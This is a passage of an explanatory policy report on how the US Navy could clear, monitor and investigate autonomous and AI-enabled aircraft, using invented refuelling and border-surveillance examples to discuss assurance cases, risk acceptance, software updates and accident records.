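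A civil regulator could not easily proceed without such standards, because civil certification depends on compliance. If software falls short of the required level of assurance, the aircraft may not be certified. In the military system, an authorised official can accept the shortfall as a risk. The Navy could therefore clear the refuelling aircraft before the standards exist, so it matters more who accepts the risk and what that person has read.

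### A model file for one task

NAVAIR's 2016 manual requires an airworthiness qualification plan for every new type of aircraft. The plan should set out the criteria, standards, methods of compliance and data on which the clearance will rest. The table shows a possible core of such a plan for refuelling. In this invented example, an unmanned aircraft refuels from an F/A-18 tanker over the open sea, in daylight and in no more than light turbulence. Nobody supervises it from when it reaches the pre-contact point behind the drogue until it has backed away.

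| Technical area | Question | Acceptable evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | What could go wrong, and who has accepted the risk? | A hazard list that includes running short of fuel near a foreign coast, with signed acceptances | A hazard that nobody has rated or accepted |
| Software | Do the monitor and backup meet their specifications, and is this the network that the team tested? | Full analysis and testing of the monitor and backup; records of the network's version and training data | A change to the network's weights after the tests |
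| Flying qualities | Can the aircraft hold its position in the tanker's wake? | Flights at the highest and lowest permitted speeds, heights and weights | Swings that grow as the probe nears the drogue |
| Flight controls | Can the backup move the aircraft away in time from every permitted position and speed? | Stopping distances, and flights with deliberate errors in the drogue's position | One deliberate error that ends in contact with the tanker |
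| Avionics | Do the sensors locate the drogue, and does the aircraft notice when they fail to? | Error rates in low sun, with a wet lens and under jamming | A monitor that relies on the same estimate as the controller |
| Human interaction | Can the tanker's crew tell what the aircraft will do, and send it away? | Trials with fleet crews who have not worked on the project | Crews who misread its movements or cannot send it away in time |

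The human interaction expert still has work to do when the unmanned aircraft has no operator, because people are flying the tanker a few dozen feet ahead. The tanker crew needs to know whether the unmanned aircraft is backing away because of a fault or preparing to try again.

The hardest entry to complete is the neural network's error rate. A team could propose a limit of one dangerous error in locating the drogue per 1,000 approaches, but the avionics expert would have no agreed standard to judge this against. The manual does give some guidance on the software around the network, which belongs in the most critical of three levels if it supplies flight-critical data and no backup is immediately available. An independent way of locating the coupler, which the monitor needs anyway, could move the network's software to the second level.

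A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 offers a useful model for record-keeping. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that development teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and the developers remain fully accountable for the code. The instruction covers AI that helps write software, not a neural network that guides an aircraft, but the Navy could ask for the same records about the drogue images.

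None of the six areas covers whether a sensible pilot would keep trying to refuel. Pilots who are qualified to refuel should therefore review the file too. They could, for example, decide when the aircraft must stop trying. Suppose the nearest approved airfield is 200 nautical miles away, or 30 minutes at 400 knots. Each attempt takes 5 minutes, and the Navy wants a 20-minute reserve. The aircraft then needs 30 + 20 + 3 × 5 = 65 minutes of fuel to make three attempts. If it arrives with 60 minutes of fuel, it may try only twice. With this rule, a failed refuelling should not leave the software to choose between ditching at sea and landing on a foreign runway.

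The last column of the table also gives the contractor a list of what to fix. The Pentagon has begun to require reasons for refusals in another field, the approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum that requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. It also says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memorandum doesn't cover flight clearances. If the Navy copied it, approvals should need a signed explanation too, because otherwise a busy official would find it easier to approve than to refuse.

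### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out why the evidence in a file justifies a clearance. Thousands of test results may not show this on their own. The case consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For example, "the network rarely makes a dangerous error" is a claim, and 3,000 approaches without a dangerous error are evidence for it. The argument has to include reasons to think those approaches resemble the ones the aircraft will fly in service.

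One branch of the case for refuelling might start from the claim that an error by the neural network will cause a collision with the tanker in at most one approach in a million (an invented figure). Three smaller claims support this claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes a dangerous error in at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 varied approaches without one | All the drogues were new and clean |
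| The monitor and backup fail to deal with at most 1 such error in 1,000 | 3,000 deliberate errors, all dealt with | The deliberate errors were easier to detect than real ones |
| Nothing that causes the error also disables the monitor or backup | Analysis of shared power, computers and data | A fault that affects both |

The argument multiplies the first two figures:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Each set of trials gives 95% confidence in its own figure, so the confidence that both figures hold is at least 90%.

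The multiplication is valid only if the third claim is true. Suppose that 1% of the network's dangerous errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a power fault in a shared computer. The probability of a collision becomes

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000, which is 11 times the original claim. Running more approaches of the same kind would not correct this. A reviewer who saw only the two totals of 3,000 might never ask about the shared computer, while a reviewer who saw the whole branch would find the weak claim quickly.

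An assurance case can be neatly presented and still be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case, the British term for an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the most probable cause of the fire, fuel reaching a hot pipe. When the company presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

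The Nimrod project had also hired an independent adviser, which, according to Haddon-Cave, supported the case without checking it properly. For the refuelling aircraft, NAVAIR could instead pay a small team to look for reasons to reject the clearance, and include the team's report in the file even if the official signs.

### Who may accept the risk

Under Pentagon policy, the rank of the official who accepts a risk depends on its rating under MIL-STD-882E.

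| Risk level | Who accepts it for a Navy programme | Must the fleet or test user formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The Assistant Secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition | Yes |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

The technical area experts identify the risks but do not accept them. The airworthiness office then checks that the right officials have accepted them and issues the clearance. According to NAVAIR's manual, if the office issues the clearance despite doubts about airworthiness, flying becomes an operational decision based on risk, which leaves the choice to the command that wants to use the aircraft.

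A rating therefore determines who must agree to accept a risk. The invented border crossing in which nobody was hurt rated Medium, even at ten crossings per aircraft. A programme manager could accept that risk without the fleet's formal agreement, although a fleet commander would have to deal with the foreign government's reaction. If the Navy changed its severity table so that the same crossings rated Serious, a more senior official would have to sign and the fleet would have to agree.

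Accepting hazards one at a time can also keep the decision at too low a level. Suppose an aircraft has ten separate hazards, each with a 0.9 in a million probability of killing someone over the aircraft's service life. Each hazard is Improbable, so its risk is Medium and the programme manager may accept it. But the chance that at least one kills someone is about nine in a million. A single hazard with that probability would be Remote and its risk Serious. A summary of the combined risk, accepted at the level that the total requires, would prevent this.

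Even the right signature shows only that an official knew of a risk and considered it tolerable. If the surveillance aircraft hit the coastguard plane, the Assistant Secretary might say that he or she had accepted a small probability of collision, but not a patrol 15 nautical miles off that coast. The commanding officer might reply that the clearance allowed the patrol, and both could be right. The Assistant Secretary may also have left the post years before, since a programme such as the MQ-25A lasts much longer than most appointments.

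Congressman Don Bacon made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's use of AI at a hearing in May 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), he said the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The article reports on an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

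The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said that their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction. The findings do not directly concern flight clearances, but they suggest that NAVAIR should not wait for the department's AI staff to define responsibilities for it.

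### What the record should name

The Navy could attach a short record to each clearance that lets software make decisions a pilot would otherwise make. Unlike the risk matrix, the record would name the decisions and the people. For the refuelling aircraft, it might contain the following entries, whose details are again invented.

| Entry | For the refuelling aircraft |
|---|---|
| Decisions delegated to the software | Whether an object is the drogue, when to move forward, when to back away and whether to try again |
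| Decisions that people keep | Which tanker to use, where to meet it and whether to continue the mission if refuelling fails |
| Limits | One type of tanker, daylight, light turbulence, at most three attempts, and enough fuel for an approved airfield |
| Accepting official | A name and post, the date, and the risk in plain words: "The aircraft may hit the tanker and kill its crew" |
| Commander's duties | Check the weather, fuel and tanker type; brief the tanker's crew; stop the flights if the aircraft does something nobody can explain |
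| Person who will explain an accident | A named officer with access to the full file |

The record would also make it easier to divide responsibility after an accident. If the aircraft stayed within its limits and the commander had carried out every duty, the accepting official would have to explain why the Navy trusted the software. A commander who had sent the aircraft to refuel at night would have to answer for that decision. If the contractor had hidden a known danger, the record would show that the official had accepted the risk without knowing about it. The record would not settle the philosophical question of who deserves blame, and in some accidents perhaps nobody would, but the tanker crew's families would know whom to ask for an explanation.

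When officials change posts, the Navy could require each successor to read the record and sign it again within, say, 60 days, and suspend the clearance if they don't. Some would probably sign without reading much, but someone in office would always have agreed to answer for the decision.

The commander's duties need to be specific. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders who authorise or direct the use of autonomous weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander cannot check a neural network with appropriate care by looking at it, so the record should limit the duties to things he or she can check, such as the fuel, the weather and the type of tanker.

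### Rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), would probably not apply to the surveillance or refuelling aircraft. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. Costello and Adams nevertheless borrowed from an earlier version for the summit, including the principle that a person is responsible for the decision to delegate authority to a system.

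The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless exempt, such a weapon must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt, as are some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

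An armed aircraft could also avoid the review, because the review depends on who selects the target. The Air Force says that a human operator alone decides whether its Collaborative Combat Aircraft release a weapon. If so, these aircraft probably count as semi-autonomous, no matter how freely their software chooses a route. If the software steered an armed aircraft into a coastguard plane, the collision would kill the same four people, and the senior reviewers might never have considered the aircraft's route planning.

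An unarmed aircraft that passes target information to an armed ship is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses redefining "weapon system" to cover the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. The aircraft might then need a senior review whenever it was part of such a chain.

The definitions may change soon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision mainly added explanations, a flowchart for officials and a working group, without major new limits on developing such weapons. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed annually. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions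 Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July and urged the department to tighten its definitions. No updated text appears to be public in late 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego expressed concern that a rapid update to the directive could put American and allied forces at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the risk if a revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. Until the department publishes the revised text, nobody outside it can tell whether his concern is justified. The evidence file for an armed aircraft should state which version of the directive the reviewers applied.

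### Rules on testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and provides procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its title is not limited to weapons, so it is more relevant to an unarmed aircraft than Directive 3000.09. For developmental testing, the department has issued two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers autonomous systems. They can help a team plan its tests, but they do not determine what NAVAIR will accept.

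The office that issued the manual is now much smaller. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He said the cut would remove duplicated work, since the services have their own operational testers. The Navy's testers could still run the trials of a refuelling aircraft, but fewer people outside the Navy would be available to question the results.

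More changes may follow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends watching the Pentagon's unmanned systems office for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A separate Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon was planning in December to establish the command by October 2027, but support in Congress was uncertain.

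Having the same organisation test and deploy an aircraft could make the tests more realistic, because the testers would know how units intend to use it. It could also pressure them to pass an aircraft their commander wants in service. A certifier who receives such results should find out who could have stopped the deployment, and whether the testers reported to that person.

### Interim clearances, licences and duty holders

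The Navy could clear the refuelling aircraft under the interim clearance it already uses, license the software in stages as it does pilots, or name people who are accountable for the aircraft's operation, as the British do. Each approach would handle the same events differently.

| Event | Interim clearance | Graduated licence | British duty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refuelling without supervision | NAVAIR sets limits and an expiry date | The software gets a licence for daylight and one type of tanker | An engineer answers for the design, and a commander decides whether the risk to life is tolerable |
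| 300 refuellings without a failure | The programme asks for wider limits | The software takes the test for the next licence, such as night refuelling | The commander and the engineer review the safety case |
| A near miss that nobody can explain | NAVAIR restricts the flights | The licensing authority suspends the licence | The commander stops the flights |
| A fatal error | Several officials have signed different things | The licence does not say who answers | The investigation starts with the named commander and engineer |

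An interim clearance suits cases where the evidence is weak because it expires unless someone renews it. But Costello and Adams note that such clearances require several measures to reduce risk and are not meant for general fleet use. An official may also renew a clearance mainly because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The 2016 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed licences that allow more uses as evidence accumulates. This would let the Navy learn how the software performs in easy conditions before risking difficult ones. But success at one stage may predict little about the next. Aurora's helicopter passed at Quantico, then struggled in the desert. A pilot's licence also identifies the person responsible for the flight, and software cannot take on that responsibility.

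Early stages can also be less cautious if nobody is at risk. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that test safety policies take account of the different risk to life from uncrewed systems. This argument doesn't fit refuelling from a crewed F/A-18 very well, because the tanker's crew could die. If the Navy used the unmanned MQ-25A as the tanker for the first trials, a collision over empty sea would destroy both aircraft but kill nobody.

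The British arrangement grew out of the Nimrod review. The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2010, distinguishes between an aircraft that is safe to operate and one that is operated safely. An engineer called the type airworthiness authority answers for the design. Duty holders answer for its operation at three levels of command, from the head of the service down to, typically, the commander of a station or force. They are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. They must stop the flying if they cannot keep the risk at that level.

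Autonomy blurs this division. If the surveillance aircraft's software turns towards the coast at the wrong moment, the design was arguably unsafe, but the turn was also an operating decision that a pilot would once have made. The engineer and the duty holder would therefore have to agree in writing on each decision they delegate to the software. The duty also concerns risk to life, so a British duty holder could easily overlook a harmless border crossing, which the American severity ratings do not cover either.

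The three arrangements are compatible. NAVAIR could use its existing authority to issue an interim clearance for daylight refuelling from one type of tanker and to widen it in stages, with a separate test for each. Naming a duty holder would take an order from higher up, because NAVAIR does not command the squadrons that would fly the aircraft. The duty holder would also need access to the contractor's test results and the power to refuse a flight. Otherwise, the officer would take the blame for risks they could not assess or control.

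## Keeping the clearance valid: software changes, monitoring and investigation

An official signs a clearance based on evidence about one version of an aircraft doing one job. The Navy recertifies its carrier landing system at fixed intervals, but for most aircraft a permanent clearance lasts until something changes. When software makes the decisions, a change that looks trivial can matter a great deal. If an accident follows, investigators trying to explain the software's decisions depend on what someone arranged to record.

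### What makes a clearance lapse

Under NAVAIR's *Airworthiness and CYBERSAFE Process Manual* (2016), a clearance is valid only for the configuration, envelope and operations it names, and only while the Navy maintains the aircraft by approved methods. Officials must evaluate certain changes to decide whether the aircraft needs a new clearance.

| Change | Treatment in the 2016 manual | Added concern when software decides |
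|---|---|---|
| New software version | Officials evaluate any software change, including changes to an unmanned aircraft's control station | The new version may choose differently in the same situation |
| Retrained network | No separate rule, so it counts as a software change | The code may be identical, with only the weights changed |
| New sensor | Officials evaluate equipment that connects to aircraft systems or could interfere with them | The network may misread images from a camera it was not trained on |
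| New mission | Officials evaluate missions outside the operating manual's intended use | Limits that suit cargo flights may not suit a rescue |
| New theatre | Not among the listed triggers | Plants, traffic, jamming and borders all differ |

The last row is a gap for learned software. A squadron could move a helicopter whose software was trained to recognise obstacles in Virginia to California without changing anything on the list, because the aircraft itself stays the same. If the clearance limits the aircraft to a named terrain or region, the move counts as a change of operations and officials have to review it.

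Retraining could also escape review because NAVAIR generally requires no clearance for changes to user data files in subsystems that do not affect flight, and a developer may well store a network's weights in a data file. A network that steers the aircraft clearly affects flight, but the clearance should still identify the weights as part of the software.

### Testing an update

Before releasing an update, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the new version still does what the old one did. With ordinary code, they can trace which functions use the altered lines and focus the tests on those. That doesn't work for a neural network, because most of its weights contribute to most of its outputs.

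A program with only two weights is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose it scores each object in a landing zone from its height in inches, h, and the strength of its laser reflection, r, from 0 to 1. It rejects the spot if

0.10h + 0.5r ≥ 1

A 12-inch tumbleweed with a reflection of 0.1 scores 1.25, so the program rejects a spot that a pilot would accept. The developers retrain the program on pictures of tumbleweeds, which lowers the weight on height to 0.07. The tumbleweed now scores 0.89, so the helicopter can land. But the score for an 8-inch rock with a reflection of 0.8 also falls, from 1.20 to 0.96, so the helicopter can now land on the rock, although nobody meant to change how the program treats rocks.

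In a larger network, a small change in the weights, Δw, changes the output for an input x by approximately

∇f(x) · Δw

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for that input. Retraining picks Δw to suit the tumbleweeds. The product can be just as large for a very different object that happens to depend on the same weights, and with millions of weights nobody can find those objects by inspection. The Department of Defense likewise warns in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that black-box components perform unpredictably in untested scenarios.

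A software update can improve the overall score while breaking cases that used to work. Suppose the old version gets 200 of 10,000 stored cases wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong. The new version may have corrected 110 cases and broken 60 that the old one got right. A certifier should ask to see those 60, since one of them may be worse than all the errors that were corrected.

In their opinion essay *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) argue that a main advantage of autonomy over human pilots is that software, once fixed, won't make the same mistake twice. This is fair for a coding error that engineers guard against with a permanent test. But retraining a network can undo an earlier correction, so the test cases for past mistakes have to stay in the test set permanently.

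### Frozen versions and learning in service

According to Rivera and Dietrich, most developers of learned aviation software intend to freeze a version that meets the requirements, test it heavily and have it certified. Aircraft in service then collect data, which the developers use to train the next version on the ground. In the meantime, every aircraft flies a known version, so a lesson from one aircraft applies to the others.

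Software with a known flaw can stay in service while the fix waits for approval. Rivera and Dietrich wrote that civil certification often took years and cost millions of dollars, while some cars received updates every couple of weeks.

The alternative is to let the aircraft learn as it flies. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes test flights of a system with a "learn-on-the-fly" capability on the X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16. The next version is meant to correct flight control errors through online learning. This could save a damaged aircraft whose controls no longer respond as designed. But if aircraft keep learning, each one's software changes after every flight and differs from the software on the others.

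NAVAIR's manual leaves limited room for this, because a clearance may permit defined changes in software gains or parameters. A flight controller that adjusts one gain between two tested limits might qualify, but a network that changes how it identifies threats would not, since nobody could define the changes in advance.

Operating conditions can change even when the software is frozen. The 2016 IDA study, as Costello summarises it, found that autonomous systems with machine learning need constant monitoring throughout their lives, in addition to initial tests. The Navy could also run a new version on board without giving it control and compare its choices with those of the cleared version. This would reveal disagreements cheaply, but it would not show how a flight would have continued under the new version's control.

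### The conflict with fast delivery

Frequent updates leave little flight evidence for each software version. Suppose a fleet makes 3,600 flights in a year without a failure. If the software stays the same, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,600, or one flight in 1,200. If a new version arrives every two weeks, each version makes only about 140 flights, and the bound for the current version is about 3/140, or roughly one flight in 47.

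General Atomics had a similar problem with the autopilot it blamed for the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026. Its president told Aviation Week that the company had 9.3 million flight hours on its standard autopilot but only about 43 flights on the new one, and that it was moving quickly, as the customer had asked. Even 43 flawless flights would have left an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate per flight.

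Slow certification has drawbacks too. Schrage's 2023 presentation *Open IMA* cites the F-35, for which Lockheed Martin cut its expected deliveries that year to 97 aircraft, from the 147 to 153 originally planned. The company attributed the delays to certifying software for the jet's upgraded electronics, though two suppliers were also late with hardware.

### Separating flight software from mission software

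For its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force has tried to resolve the conflict by dividing the software. Flight autonomy carries out basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out requests from a pilot in another aircraft. An Air Force commander called it "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. A government-owned standard called A-GRA (Autonomy Government Reference Architecture) defines how the two connect, so that developers can update the mission software often without endangering the aircraft's airworthiness.

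The Air Force also buys the two separately. It chose six vendors for mission software and funded three of them for the first of two six-month competitive phases, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to select a primary supplier by summer 2027. A vendor earns its full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. That rewards quick improvement, but a certifier would want to know whether the contract also rewards reporting faults.

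On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew a set of test points with Shield AI's Hivemind software, switched to Anduril's Lattice in the air and flew the same points again. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported in November that Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. These flights are good evidence that the interface works, but much weaker evidence about whether an update can introduce a bad decision, because new software can still choose badly after a smooth switch.

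Open Arsenal's own project page, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, advertises moving software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". That is the time needed to install and connect the software, and reviewing it may take much longer. The page also promotes updating the whole unmanned fleet simultaneously, so any fault in an update would reach every aircraft on the same day. Releasing the update to two aircraft first, and then to ten, would limit how many received the fault.

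More evidence may come from Emerald Flag, an exercise in December 2026 that includes both companies' aircraft. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release limited details afterwards (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

For the separation to justify skipping a full review of each update, a certifier would need evidence that:

- the mission software cannot take memory, processing time or data channels that the flight software needs;
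- the flight software refuses any command that would exceed the aircraft's limits;
- the aircraft stays safe if the mission software stops, sends old data or changes over in the middle of a manoeuvre;
- somebody has tested the combination again after a change to either side.

Civil aviation already has methods for much of this. Schrage pointed to DO-297, a standard for separate functions that share computers. It lets authorities approve modules one at a time. EASA approved the first such module, from Thales, in June 2019. Schrage complained that the US Army's airworthiness criteria still did not accept this approach as a means of compliance.

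The aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for integrating the two kinds of software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If a rival company supplies the mission software, the manufacturer may be held accountable for a combined system it only partly understands.

The nearest naval equivalent is the "green box" clearance, which lets a team change software versions without a new clearance. NAVAIR considers these clearances case by case and generally limits them to flight tests of systems that cannot affect airworthiness, so extending the idea to fleet aircraft would be a large change from current practice.

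The X-62A is the best precedent for keeping a trusted part constant while the rest changes. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, and that the core system stayed the same when engineers upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Safety pilots were also on board, so the trips were not the only safeguard.

Separation would not have prevented the YFQ-42A crash, because the fault was in the autopilot, which is on the flight side. It also does not stop a command that is well within the aircraft's limits but sends the aircraft somewhere it should not go.

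### A route-planning update near a border

Suppose the invented surveillance aircraft picks the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = length of the route + P / closest distance to the border

Distances are in nautical miles, and P sets how strongly the planner avoids the border. A storm lies ahead. The seaward route is 60 miles long and stays 10 miles from the border, while the landward route is 40 miles long and passes 2 miles from it.

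| Version | P | Cost of seaward route | Cost of landward route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 60 + 6 = 66 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Seaward |
| New | 40 | 60 + 4 = 64 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Landward |

The developers lowered P because operators on another coast had complained about long detours. They changed nothing else, so every flight control test gives the same result as before. But the aircraft now passes 2 miles from the border instead of 10. It needs 1.8 miles to turn back in still air and at least 2.2 with a 40-knot wind towards the coast, so one mistaken turn could now carry it across the border.

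NAVAIR's 2016 rules probably would not catch this. Under those rules, the class desk decides whether a change to a mission planning system, which prepares data for the aircraft to load, needs a clearance. A change that doesn't affect airworthiness or safety of flight doesn't need one. An engineer who applied the same test to the onboard planner could reasonably conclude that the aircraft is as airworthy as before.

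The Navy could write a minimum distance from the border into the clearance. An update that let the aircraft fly closer than that would then change the envelope and require a review. Engineers could also make 3 miles a fixed limit in the planner, so that it could not go closer to shorten a route. For the regression test, they could replay 5,000 stored storms through both versions and compare how close each version brought the aircraft to the border.

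### Recording the decision

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need more than the aircraft's track. The entries below are for the invented collision with the coastguard plane.

| Record | What to save | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor data and the estimated course of each nearby aircraft | Whether a sensor failed or the software misread good data |
| Software version | The exact code, weights, maps and settings, including P | Whether this was the version that NAVAIR cleared |
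| Options considered | Each possible turn and its score | Whether the software had rejected a safer turn |
| Monitor actions | Readings, warnings and changes of controller | Whether the backup took over too late |
| Operator commands | Alerts as displayed, with the time each command left and arrived | Whether the operator had a real chance to intervene |

All of these need a common clock. Engineers can then rerun the decision, correct the coastguard plane's course in the inputs and see whether the software still turns towards the coast. The rerun is better evidence of the cause than an explanation the software generates afterwards, which may not match how it made the choice.

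At an assumed 50 megabytes per second, a ten-hour flight produces 1.8 terabytes of data, which is manageable to store but far too much to send over most satellite links. If the aircraft ditches in deep water to keep its equipment out of foreign hands, the full record sinks with it, so the aircraft should also send a short summary as it flies. At 1 kilobyte per second, the summary would total 36 megabytes for the whole flight.

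No published naval rule appears to assign custody of such records. The squadron is best placed to download them after each flight, and NAVAIR could keep every cleared version of the software and a computer that can run it. The contractor needs copies to fix faults but should not hold the only ones, because the families may sue it. After an accident, an organisation outside all three, such as the Naval Safety Command, could seal the originals.

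### The safety investigation and the legal investigation

The Navy normally investigates a serious aircraft accident twice. A mishap board looks for causes to prevent another accident. It usually includes an aviation safety officer, a flight surgeon and officers who know how the Navy flies and maintains the aircraft. A separate legal investigation, under the Manual of the Judge Advocate General, collects evidence for discipline, claims and the official account. Members of the mishap board do not serve on the legal investigation.

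The mishap board can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Navy may not use statements made under that promise, or the board's analysis, to discipline anyone, take away a pilot's flight status or decide a claim, so a mechanic can admit to skipping an inspection without supplying evidence for a court-martial. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could withhold such statements from a manufacturer that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

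The privilege does not cover facts, so both investigations can use flight recordings, maintenance records and wreckage. The legal investigators can also question the mechanic again under the usual legal protections.

| Question after the collision | Mishap board | Legal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the software turn towards the coast? | Reruns the decision and tests possible causes | Can use the same recordings but must reach its own conclusion |
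| Did anyone know of the weakness? | May hear this in confidence | Has to establish it from documents and usable testimony |
| Did the operator fail? | Asks whether anybody could have reacted in 12 seconds | Asks whether the operator was negligent |
| What follows? | Recommendations on software, training and limits | Discipline, claims or a finding that nobody was at fault |

A human pilot's reasons for a turn may exist only in confidential testimony. A software record is factual, so the legal investigators can use it too, which should help the families get an explanation. Investigators now most need candour from the programmers and testers. A promise of confidentiality can cover contractors' staff, but an engineer may still hesitate to describe a known fault, because the *Boyle* defence depends on the company having warned the government about it.

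Investigators will also need the manufacturer's help to understand the software. General Atomics reviewed its own YFQ-42A crash jointly with the Air Force, and technical authorities then endorsed the corrected software. A joint review is a sensible way to find a fault quickly, but the legal investigators would need an independent expert who could run the software to find out whether a company had concealed a fault.

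A border crossing in which nobody is hurt probably wouldn't trigger either investigation automatically, because it isn't a mishap. The squadron could file a hazard report, and a commander could order an inquiry. The Navy could decide beforehand to require both for any crossing it cannot explain.

### What another state could demand to see

The coastguard crew's government could ask for the full record but would have no general right to receive it. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules on accident investigation, covers civil aircraft, and a coastguard plane on police duty is a state aircraft. If the surveillance aircraft hit an airliner instead, the country leading the investigation could request all relevant information, though governments often withhold military data. After shooting down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Soviet Union secretly recovered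 the flight recorders, and Russia did not hand over the tapes until 1993.

An international court could ask for documents if it had jurisdiction. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. But it held that a state may rely more freely on inference when its opponent controls the territory where the evidence lies. The coastguard crew's government could argue that the same should apply to software only the United States can inspect.

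The United States might want to disclose something anyway, as it did when it released the drone video from the Black Sea. It could prepare an unclassified extract with the aircraft's track, the time of the alert and a plain account of the error. The scores of the rejected turns would be more convincing, but an opponent could use them to learn how to provoke the same mistake. Other governments might reasonably ask what had changed since the accident, and the Navy could describe the new limits without releasing the code.

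### Widening, suspending and withdrawing the envelope

NAVAIR can issue a temporary flight envelope restriction while engineers work on a problem. The message announcing it should state the restriction, the reason for it and the conditions for lifting it. For autonomous software, NAVAIR could set some of the triggers for a restriction before the first flight.

Suppose tests suggest that the border monitor will intervene twice in every 1,000 flight hours. If interventions are independent, fewer than one in 200 such periods would have seven or more by chance. Seven would be a good reason to restrict the aircraft even if it never crossed the border. A single long storm could cause several interventions, so engineers should check for that before concluding that the software is at fault.

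| Decision | Possible conditions |
|---|---|
| Widen | Enough trials of the current version in the new conditions, and no unexplained event outstanding |
| Restrict | More monitor interventions than expected, new jamming, or a sensor that has degraded |
| Suspend | A dangerous decision nobody can explain, a missing record, or a version that does not match the clearance |
| Withdraw | A cause that engineers cannot correct, a false assumption behind the clearance, or no official willing to accept the risk |

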